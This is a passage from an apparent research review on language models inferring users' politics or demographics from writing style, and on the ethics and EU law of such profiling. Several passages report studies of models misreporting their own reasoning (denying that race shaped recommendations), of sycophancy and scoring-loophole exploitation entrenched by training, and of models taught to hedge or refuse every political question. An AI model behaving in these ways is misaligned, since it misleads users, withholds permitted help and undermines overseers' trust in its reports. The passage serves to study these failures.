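*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear erasure poses a dilemma whenever the attribute to be erased is correlated with something the model needs. Suppose the model has to detect whether a text is casual, so that it can reply in a suitable tone, but should not detect whether the writer favours the increase.

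Suppose one internal number averages 1 for casual texts and 0 for formal ones. If 60 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents write casually, it averages 0.6 for supporters and 0.4 for opponents. LEACE has to make those two averages equal. It can remove the difference between casual and formal texts, but that destroys information the model needs. Otherwise it has to mix in other evidence of opinion, so that supporters score lower than opponents within each style. For example, casual supporters could average 0.8 and formal supporters −0.2, while opponents stay at 1 and 0. Both groups then average 0.4 overall, but among casual texts alone, a lower number is evidence that the writer is a supporter.

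He and colleagues found this kind of leak in practice, though in images rather than text. They used LEACE on celebrity photographs with 85 pairs of correlated attributes. In all four image models they tested, they could still detect the erased attribute among photographs that shared the other attribute. With chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube when they compared patients with the same diagnosis, although an ordinary test had suggested that nobody could learn more about the tube than the diagnosis already revealed.

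Their own method equalises the averages within each group. In the example, it makes the average for casual supporters match the average for casual opponents, and does the same for formal supporters and opponents. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, without leaking much more within each diagnosis. It can't hide what can be inferred from the useful information, which in the example is style. Someone who knew only that 60 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents write casually could still use style to rank a random supporter above a random opponent 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

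A linear probe that does no better than chance is weak evidence that erasure worked, because LEACE guarantees that result on the data used to fit it. A more informative audit would train non-linear probes, test them on new writers, and check the casual and formal groups separately.

### Steering the model's picture of the user

Steering leaves the information in place but pushes the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it writes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether this could correct a model's assumptions about a user. They scripted 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In many of these conversations, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group.

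The models picked up these hints, though their answers to direct questions rarely showed it. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, a probe of the internals of Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 7.4 percent when the content was neutral. Yet when users asked directly about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time, so asking a model what it has inferred is evidently a poor way to find out. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when a user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

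Steering worked well when the user had stated an identity that clashed with the stereotypes. It made the stated group the model's most likely guess in more than 77 percent of conversations, and for many groups in every conversation. When the user had stated nothing, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information" instead. This mostly failed, and the models' indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Stronger steering also made answers mention the user's group more and more, until they consisted of nothing else.

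The minimum-wage writers have not stated their politics, and steering failed in cases like theirs. The method can replace a wrong guess with a fact the user has supplied, but it can't yet stop a model from guessing. The experiment also used topics rather than styles as cues, and the attributes it tested were demographic.

Steering can also make a model follow a user's style more closely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to switch to standard English when continuing text in that dialect. Steering them along a "dialect" direction improved the dialect match about twice as much as the best alternative, and largely preserved their fluency in standard English. Users who want a reply in their own dialect might welcome this, but it strengthens the connection between their style and the model's. A developer who used it would need to check that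 it didn't also change the model's opinions.

### What ordinary assistant training leaves in place

Developers already train assistants to give careful, balanced answers, but this seems to do little to weaken the link for dialect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with three methods that use people's preferences between answers, and repeated one of them with Mistral 7B. They then measured which traits the models associated with each dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues had done, and found that the overall pattern barely changed.

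Fine-tuning Llama on example answers before the preference training made its associations harder to shift. Preference training raised the probability of a trait after a text in African-American English, relative to its standard version, by roughly 19 percent on average without that step and about 5 percent with it. Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 training samples into African-American English, because the models might have seen too little of the dialect. Training on the translations shifted the associations somewhat, but the general pattern remained.

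These results show that it isn't safe to count on general training to solve the problem. Training aimed at dialect might still work, since the preference data here was about being helpful and harmless in general.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan information inside Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training. Tam had earlier trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a direction in the assistant version's internal numbers that separated the parties. This direction ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time.

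Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, while the assistant version described the policy neutrally. The base model's scores along the partisan direction spanned 1.75, while the assistant's spanned only 0.40. Tam cautions against reading the base model's scores as a measure of its politics, because the direction came from the assistant version.

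Tam concludes that assistant training left the partisan information in the model but disconnected it from the model's answers. When Tam pushed the base model and the assistant towards particular political features as they wrote, such as attacks on Joe Biden, the base model's text became partisan and the assistant's stayed balanced. But Tam also cites earlier work in which pushing the same assistant along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some subjects, so training probably weakened the connection without cutting it.

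The experiment covered one small model from 2024. If its result holds for other models, ordinary training partly achieves one kind of removal, since answers depend less on partisan information that the model still has. Tam warns that a long conversation with someone whose politics the model can infer might bring the partisanship back, though the experiment didn't test this.

The feature that contributed most to the assistant's remaining score represented formal prose with numbered points and cited sources. Tam examined the feature's partisan split in 20 tweets, and 18 were by Republicans, although their subjects varied widely. A probe for party may therefore partly detect register, and a "Republican" result from a model's internals may reflect only the presence of a list.

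### Training for the same answer

A consistency objective targets the answers directly. The developer writes each question in two styles, *x* and *x*′, and trains the model to minimise

task loss + λ × difference(answer to *x*, answer to *x*′)

Suppose a model leads with job losses in 30 percent of its replies to the casual version of the minimum-wage question and 50 percent of its replies to the formal one. The penalty pushes the two percentages toward each other. To let the tone vary, the developer has to make the penalty compare facts, emphasis and stance instead of exact words.

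This makes answers independent of style but doesn't remove the model's ability to infer a viewpoint. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the answers are good. It falls to zero if the model leads with job losses 40 percent of the time for both writers, if it always does so for both, or if it refuses to answer either of them.

The ideal behind the penalty is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define as

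*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for every pair of styles *z* and *z*′. *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been in style *z* with everything else unchanged, and *f* is the model's output. Nobody can observe the same person writing the same text both ways, so a developer has to create the second version or look for statistical signs of invariance in ordinary data.

Veitch and colleagues show that the statistical pattern expected of an invariant model depends on whether the label it predicts influences the text or comes after it. A reviewer's opinion of a film influences the review, so the model's predictions should be unrelated to the unwanted feature among reviews with the same rating. This matches the fairness standard of equal error rates. Helpfulness votes come after the text, and if they share an outside cause with the feature, the predictions should be unrelated to the feature across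 all reviews. Estimating a writer's politics seems closer to the film example, since opinions shape what people write.

Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. In one test, Veitch and colleagues added a meaningless marker to "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews, so that these words became misleading clues to the score. Changing the marker reversed as few as 1.4 percent of predictions with the right penalty, but at least 2.8 percent with the wrong one, and strong versions of the wrong penalty badly damaged accuracy. In another test, the wrong penalty made a model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

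Even the right penalty slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training data, because the model could no longer use the correlation. The penalty helped when the correlation changed. One model trained without a penalty did worse than chance on reviews in which the correlation had reversed.

Consistency training goes wrong when restyling changes the meaning. In the essay task by Jin and colleagues, only the standard prompt asked for specific reasons, so penalising a model for answering the two prompts differently would teach it to ignore part of a request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reduces this risk in its audit by keeping only examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable. This makes the test cleaner, but it may exclude sentences whose dialect grammar is hardest to translate, which are the ones most likely to be misunderstood.

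### Balanced answers and entrenched faults

The best results for political consistency come from pairs of topics rather than pairs of styles. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had an AI judge compare the answers. They scored how evenly a model's rhetoric treated the two sides and how helpful the model was.

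| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The training used only about 1,000 prompts. Phan and colleagues multiplied the reward for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a balanced but evasive answer received little reward. They needed both scores because rewarding balance alone taught the model to hedge or refuse on every subject, and rewarding helpfulness alone taught it to argue for whatever position fit the prompt.

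This changes the opinions and slant a model expresses, whoever is asking. One could apply the same method to pairs of styles, and it would still need the safeguard against evasive answers. But Phan and colleagues didn't vary the user's style, so a model could do well on their test and still treat casual and formal writers differently.

Consistency training can also spread a fault that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave 108 models bad habits and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of these used pairs of prompts, one plain and one containing a cue that tends to trigger the bad habit. One trained the model to answer the second prompt as it had answered the first, and the other trained it to match its internal activations instead of its answers.

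The version that matched answers reduced the exploitation of scoring loopholes by 48.5 percentage points, and the version that matched internal numbers reduced it by 55.2. But sycophancy rose by 10.0 points with matched answers and 18.8 with matched internal numbers. In the sycophancy test, a user proposed a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and asked whether it was right. The increase from matching answers was less reliable, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs.

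Africa and Mani explain that their sycophantic models often flattered the user even in response to the plain prompt. Training then taught the models to copy those answers. The same methods had reduced sycophancy in earlier studies, which started with models that answered plain prompts well. The model's prior training also seems to matter. Across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama but hardly changed in versions that Meta had already trained as assistants.

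The same thing could happen with style. Suppose a model gives the casual writer a balanced account of the minimum wage but leaves the evidence of job losses out of its answer to the formal writer. If the developer uses answers to formal questions as the standard, consistency training will teach the model to mislead both writers by leaving that evidence out. The model would then pass a test that only compares the two answers, so the developer has to check the standard answers against the evidence before training. After training, the developer would need to look for any remaining reliance on style using questions in styles that the training pairs didn't include, side-by-side judgements, and indirect requests like the festival story.

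## Which uses are legitimate inference and which are prejudice

Developers can train a model so that its guess about a user's politics doesn't change its answers, but they still have to decide which guesses should have no effect. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from the groups they belong to. A model does something similar if it guesses that a writer is probably conservative based only on how they write. Philosophers disagree about when such guesses are fair. Most of their examples involve race, but their arguments also apply to writing style.

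### Pit bulls and horoscopes

Many American towns banned pit bulls in the 1980s after the dogs had attacked children and adults. Owners objected that the bans stigmatised good-natured dogs because of a vicious few. The Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003) reports that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer disagreed, because statistics show that pit bulls are among the breeds more likely to attack. He contrasts this with the belief that Capricorns are self-confident, which has no statistical basis. He argues that everyone relies on generalisations, and that a rule based on good statistics can be fairer than letting officials judge each person by less reliable hunches.

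Schauer (2003), in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, accepts that sound generalisations must sometimes give way to justice. He thinks ethnicity may have some value in airport security, but only as one predictor among many, such as whether a passenger paid cash for a one-way ticket. Guards may rely on ethnicity too much because it is easy to see. He imagines two young men on a plane, one Middle Eastern and the other a northern European militia member just out of prison for an explosives offence, where the militia member is probably more dangerous even though he doesn't look it.

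On Schauer's view, a chatbot could guess that a writer is conservative if the stylistic cue actually predicts conservatism. The airport example suggests a risk. Every message has a style, but most say nothing about politics, so a model might rely on style simply because it is always there, even though one sentence about taxes would usually be better evidence.

### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

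A common objection to profiling is that it fails to treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, points out that this phrase has two meanings. It can mean deciding case by case, as a town might do with dogs by testing each one for safety. It can also mean respecting a person's individuality, which Eidelson traces to autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life.

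Eidelson concludes that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of that person's own choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available. An employer who rejects someone for an old criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, fails to do this. But respect never requires anyone to ignore a true and relevant fact, and sometimes it requires attention to a person's group. Eidelson notes that professors are more likely to respond to white students, so an admissions committee needs to know a student's race to tell how much initiative the student showed in finding mentors.

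People choose their political opinions much more than they choose their dialect. Suppose the casual writer who asked about the minimum wage mentioned last week that they had left the Republican Party over health care. A model that still treated them as a Republican because of their grammar would ignore the kind of evidence that matters most to Eidelson. If the writer had said nothing relevant, a modest guess about their politics would not be disrespectful in itself.

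That may seem too permissive, since chatbots constantly deal with people who have said nothing about their politics. On Eidelson's account, an otherwise harmless act can also be disrespectful because of what people take it to mean. Many users might well feel insulted to learn that a company had worked out their politics from their punctuation, and on his account that is a reason for restraint.

### Whether some beliefs need more evidence

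Basu's *Radical moral encroachment* (2019) argues for moral encroachment, the view that the amount of evidence a belief needs can depend on its moral stakes. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* criticises this view but sets out its main examples. In one, the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a party at his club in Washington, where almost all the attendants and few of the members were Black. A white woman gave him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. In another, adapted from Basu, a waiter reads that Black diners tip less on average, predicts that a Black customer will leave a small tip, and turns out to be right. Supporters of moral encroachment think the waiter's belief is wrong even though it is true.

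Sarah Moss objects to beliefs about people that rest purely on statistics. In an example that Gardiner adapts from her work, a consultant visits a firm where almost every woman is an administrative assistant. He sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one too. He hasn't ruled out that she has another job, and, on this view, moral considerations make that a possibility he can't ignore.

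Basu and Moss could therefore treat two equally probable guesses differently. If someone writes "colour", an 80 percent chance that they use "football" to mean soccer might be enough to justify believing it. An 80 percent chance that someone is conservative might not be enough, especially if the estimate rests only on how similar people usually vote. However, being conservative isn't demeaning, so it is less clear that this belief wrongs anyone. Much depends on the consequences of the belief, because a mistake matters more to someone applying for a job than to someone asking for a recipe.

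One can also require a higher probability without accepting moral encroachment, because the threshold rises with the harm a wrong guess would do. In the earlier example, slanting an answer was worthwhile only if the guess had a better than two-thirds chance of being right. If a wrong guess did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, that chance *p* would have to exceed about 91 percent, since *p* must be greater than 10(1 − *p*). This rule limits what a model does with a guess, whereas Basu's view applies even to a belief that nobody acts on. If the guess itself can wrong someone, training the model to ignore it isn't enough, and developers have a reason to erase it.

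Gardiner replies that only evidence can determine whether a belief is justified. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) summarises the argument that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or involve errors in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral. The incident at Franklin's club fits this explanation well. All the attendants wore uniforms, so the woman had better evidence in front of her than the racial make-up of the staff. But a cautious, accurate guess that the casual writer is probably conservative would pass Gardiner's test.

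*Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues that people who profile others are at fault for deciding not to suspend judgement. The reason to suspend judgement is to promote social equality, and that reason can apply whether a profile is flattering or unflattering, even if nobody acts on it. A chatbot that followed this advice would form no judgement about its user's politics, however good its evidence.

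### True statistics applied to the wrong people

*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) identifies a fault that doesn't depend on morality. People who believe a statistic usually make an unstated assumption about where else it would hold. The statistic can be accurate for the people counted and still be a poor guide to anyone else.

British spellings helped identify the Democrats' followers in Sylwester and Purver's Twitter data. A chatbot that used them to guess the politics of an American who writes "favourite" would be applying a true statistic to people it doesn't describe.

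Munton's objection is probably the hardest to answer when a model guesses politics from style, because the links between the two change with the website, the country and the year. A company could check whether a link holds among its own users, but it would have to find out their politics, which many of them would object to.

### A framework for chatbots

Jin and colleagues bring moral theory to bear on language models directly. Their causal diagram has two routes from a user's text to the answer:

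text → meaning → answer

text → user's background → answer

A model personalises implicitly if the background has an effect of its own. Formally, there must be two backgrounds, *b*₀ and *b*₁, for which

P(answer | do) ≠ P(answer | do)

Here "do" means setting the background inside the model while keeping the meaning the same. Jin and colleagues could not set it directly, so they rewrote each question in another group's style and compared the answers. A difference in the answers could mean either that the model infers a background or that it handles unfamiliar wording differently.

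They then propose three moral questions. The consequentialist question, which concerns results, is whether the tailored answer does more good than the general one, for whom and over what period. The deontological question, which concerns duties and rules, is whether using the person's background breaks a law, such as a privacy or anti-discrimination law. The contractualist question, which concerns rules that people could agree on, is whether a community would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented. Reducing deontology to the law leaves out a good deal, because profiling someone can be legal and still be disrespectful in the way Eidelson describes.

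Jin and colleagues tested these ideas in three cases, using models now several years old. To test cultural adaptation, which they consider beneficial, they wrote 1,650 questions with American and British vocabulary. All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions, with average similarity between 83 and 85 percent. This shows that the answers changed, but not that each user got the right answer for their country.

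For education, where the paper treats personalisation as harmful, the models wrote essays in response to 518 prompts in standard, African-American and second-language English, and an automatic scorer rated the essays. The paper reports a disparity only for Alpaca, an early open model, whose largest gap between two styles was 1.11 points. But by the paper's own threshold, six of the seven models had at least one significant gap. The gaps for models other than Alpaca were at most 0.32 points and didn't all favour the same style, so they don't show that one group always got worse essays.

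The last case was an echo chamber, in which a user stated a belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. When the first belief was false, GPT-4's accuracy on the next question fell by about 7 points and Llama 2 70B's by about 9. The cue was a stated belief, not a style. Jin and colleagues consider this morally mixed, because such answers may please the user while harming society. That seems too generous, since a false answer about vaccines also harms the parent who gets it.

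Under the framework, a model is also misaligned if it fails to adapt when it should. Ignoring a user's British spelling and describing only an American football would count as misalignment, just as writing worse essays for some students would.

### Recommendations that follow race

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder case, in which users might welcome tailoring or be insulted by it. The researchers sent about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some mentioned things associated with a racial group, and some only wrote in a dialect associated with one. The researchers then used government data to find the share of people of the user's race at each recommended place.

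Stating a race had a large effect on which places the models recommended for everyone except white users, and mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller effect. Dialect alone had a minimal effect on the recommendations, but it seemed to change how the models described the places. When dialect was the only cue to race, the models emphasized part-time work more for Black students and lenient admissions more for Hispanic students, although all the students had described similar grades and worries about cost.

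When users asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models often denied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighbourhood recommendations are typical. When the model had no clue to the user's race, the neighbourhoods it recommended were 12.5 percent Black on average. For Black users, the average was 17.1 percent when the model denied that race had played a part and 36.5 percent when it acknowledged an influence. Race therefore still had an effect when the models denied it, but a much smaller one than when they acknowledged it. A false denial need not be a deliberate lie, because models are often wrong about why they gave an answer.

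When models had no clues to a user's race, they recommended places much like those they recommended to white users, so users of other races had to disclose more to get a tailored list. Kantharuban and colleagues see this as a bias towards white users, though a neighbourhood isn't necessarily better for someone because more people of their race live there. They propose that models tailor recommendations to identity only when the user wants this, and always tell the user when they do.

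### Guesses that people find unjustified

More recent evidence suggests that models guess too much about their users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), a model listed stable facts about users based on their conversations, and human annotators checked the lists. The annotators questioned or rejected an additional 22 percent of these facts when the conversations were real rather than invented. Just over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In others, the model mistook the content of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience described in a fictional cover letter.

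The models also marked too many facts as relevant. Each annotator considered about 20 percent of the facts relevant to a new request, while the models chose 40 to 60 percent. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Even when the models received only facts that most annotators had found relevant, the annotators rated 54.6 percent of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

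The annotators were judging strangers' conversations and agreed with each other only moderately, so the users themselves might have judged differently. Some of the errors were easy to fix. When a small classifier flagged unsupported facts and the model revised them, the annotators' acceptance rate rose from 58 percent to over 90 percent in a small test.

People don't seem to mind some kinds of personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, and for others it had their answers to a long questionnaire. Both groups noticed the personalisation, but they didn't find the chatbot creepier or less appropriate than a control group did, and they didn't regret sharing information significantly more.

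Both groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know its user may feel presumptuous. But the group with summaries also had this reaction on the first day, before there was anything to summarise, so the instruction to personalise may have been responsible. The participants had also supplied the information themselves, so we can't tell from their reactions how people would feel about a chatbot that guessed their politics from their grammar.

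### Inferred politics in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, as it does for data about health, religion and sexual orientation. The two most relevant exceptions are that the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the information public. Someone who writes "I'm a committed Democrat" has plainly revealed a political opinion, but it is less obvious that punctuation can reveal one.

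The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the names of certain people's spouses and partners online under a Lithuanian law counted as processing data about sexual orientation, because a reader could deduce the orientation from the name. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of visits to other websites, it held that the restriction applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

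The closest legal case to guessing people's politics from their writing style involved Österreichische Post, Austria's national postal company, which used social and demographic data to estimate people's party sympathies for targeted advertising. A man was offended to discover that it had linked him to a party he disliked, and he sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he could get compensation only if he had suffered actual damage, but that the damage didn't have to be serious.

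None of these cases concerned writing style, but together they strongly suggest that a company is processing data about political opinions when it labels a user "probably conservative", even if the label is wrong. Accepting a chatbot's general terms of use would hardly count as explicit consent to that processing. Publishing casual prose also doesn't make a user's political opinion public in the way that publicly declaring support for a party does.

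The law is less clear about a model's guess at a writer's politics if the guess never becomes a label. For almost any message, the model's internal numbers may contain some evidence of the writer's politics. If that evidence were enough to make a message political data, nearly all text would count, and companies could hardly process it. The rulings don't set a minimum probability for a deduction. A regulator could more easily act against a stored political profile, or a system that demonstrably changes its answers because of one.

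Political advertising has stricter rules. Since October 2025, another EU regulation has banned targeting political advertisements online through profiling based on political opinions or other sensitive data, even with a person's consent.

### Six uses compared

Several of the same questions come up in the philosophy, the research and the law. Is the guess likely to be right about this person? Is it necessary for the task? Who suffers if it is wrong? Could the system ask the person instead? Does the person know about the guess and agree to it?

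| Use | Likely to be right? | Needed for the task? | Who bears an error? | Could the system ask? | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local adaptation from spelling | Often | Yes, if the answer depends on place | The user, slightly | Yes | Usually, from the answer |
| Identifying an author | For some well-known writers | Yes | Whoever is named | Sometimes | Often not |
| Simulating survey answers | Poorly from style alone | Rarely | People whose views it misstates | Yes | Yes, if they volunteered |
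| Answering a policy question | Only slightly better than chance | No | The user and public debate | Yes | Rarely |
| Screening applicants | Poorly, for most traits | Rarely | The applicant | Yes | Rarely |
| Political targeting | Only slightly better than chance | Useful to the campaign | The voter | Yes | Rarely |

Local adaptation is the easiest use to defend, and all of the philosophical accounts could accept it. A model can still make mistakes. If it infers from the spelling "colour" that "football" means soccer, it may describe the wrong ball to a Canadian, since the ball in Canadian football is brown. Names can mislead in the same way. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models' assumptions based on users' names sometimes assigned people to the wrong culture or overlooked differences within a culture. But a user can see and correct a mistake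 about a football, and a model can avoid it by describing both balls in one sentence.

When a model is used to identify authors, greater accuracy can make things worse. A more accurate model helps a scholar find out who wrote an old pamphlet, but it also harms an anonymous reviewer by exposing them. A wrong answer could harm an innocent colleague instead. Schauer's and Gardiner's arguments are mainly about whether a guess rests on good evidence, so they don't explain what is wrong with correctly unmasking someone. The contractualist question about consent explains it better, because reviewers agreed to write on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.

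The accounts disagree about simulating survey answers. Schauer could accept an accurate simulation, especially if researchers use only the totals and make no decisions about individuals. But according to Gardiner, Basu thinks it is a moral mistake to treat people as objects to study and predict, as Sherlock Holmes does, even if the conclusion is as harmless as what they ate for breakfast. Consent should weaken that objection for volunteers such as those Park and colleagues interviewed, but the objection still applies when a company uses people's posts without asking. Park and colleagues' results suggest that such simulations rarely need writing style.

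Whether a model may use a guess about someone's viewpoint when answering a policy question depends mostly on whether the guess is relevant. The effect of a $15 minimum wage on employment doesn't depend on who is asking, so neither Schauer's defence of accurate generalisations nor Eidelson's permission to use relevant facts justifies giving the casual writer different evidence. If the model can't tell whether someone wants the arguments for an increase, the arguments against it or both, it can ask. The accounts still disagree about whether the model may make a guess that doesn't affect the answer. Gardiner would allow it if the evidence supports it, Basu might not, and *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* would have the model suspend judgement.

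Philosophers disagree more sharply about screening job applicants. Scholes asks what, if anything, is morally wrong when an employer rejects two smokers because smokers as a group are less productive. If a writing style predicted productivity in the same way, Schauer might allow an employer to use it, particularly if the alternative were a prejudiced interviewer. Moss would object to rejecting someone on a statistic alone, and Eidelson would want the employer to consider what the applicant has done.

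The job matters too. An employer hiring an editor can fairly judge an applicant's prose, because writing is the work, but weak prose is no reason to reject a warehouse worker. Neither job makes the applicant's politics relevant. Eidelson's example of student mentors also suggests that ignoring style completely could be unfair. A recruiter who recognises that an applicant is writing in a second language may judge a slightly awkward letter more accurately.

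In political targeting, guessing a voter's views may help the campaign but not the voter. Schauer's view could justify phoning likely supporters to remind them to vote, since a wrong guess leads to little more than an unwanted call. A campaign that secretly promises different things to different voters is harder to defend, because voters can't compare the promises. A canvasser can ask people whom they support, and EU law now forbids guessing this to target online advertisements.

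The benefit to campaigns is also uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large study of political persuasion in which personalising a chatbot's arguments had only a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy. They also cite an experiment in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. Neither study inferred who people were from their writing style, so a campaign that did should expect more mistakes and probably a smaller effect.
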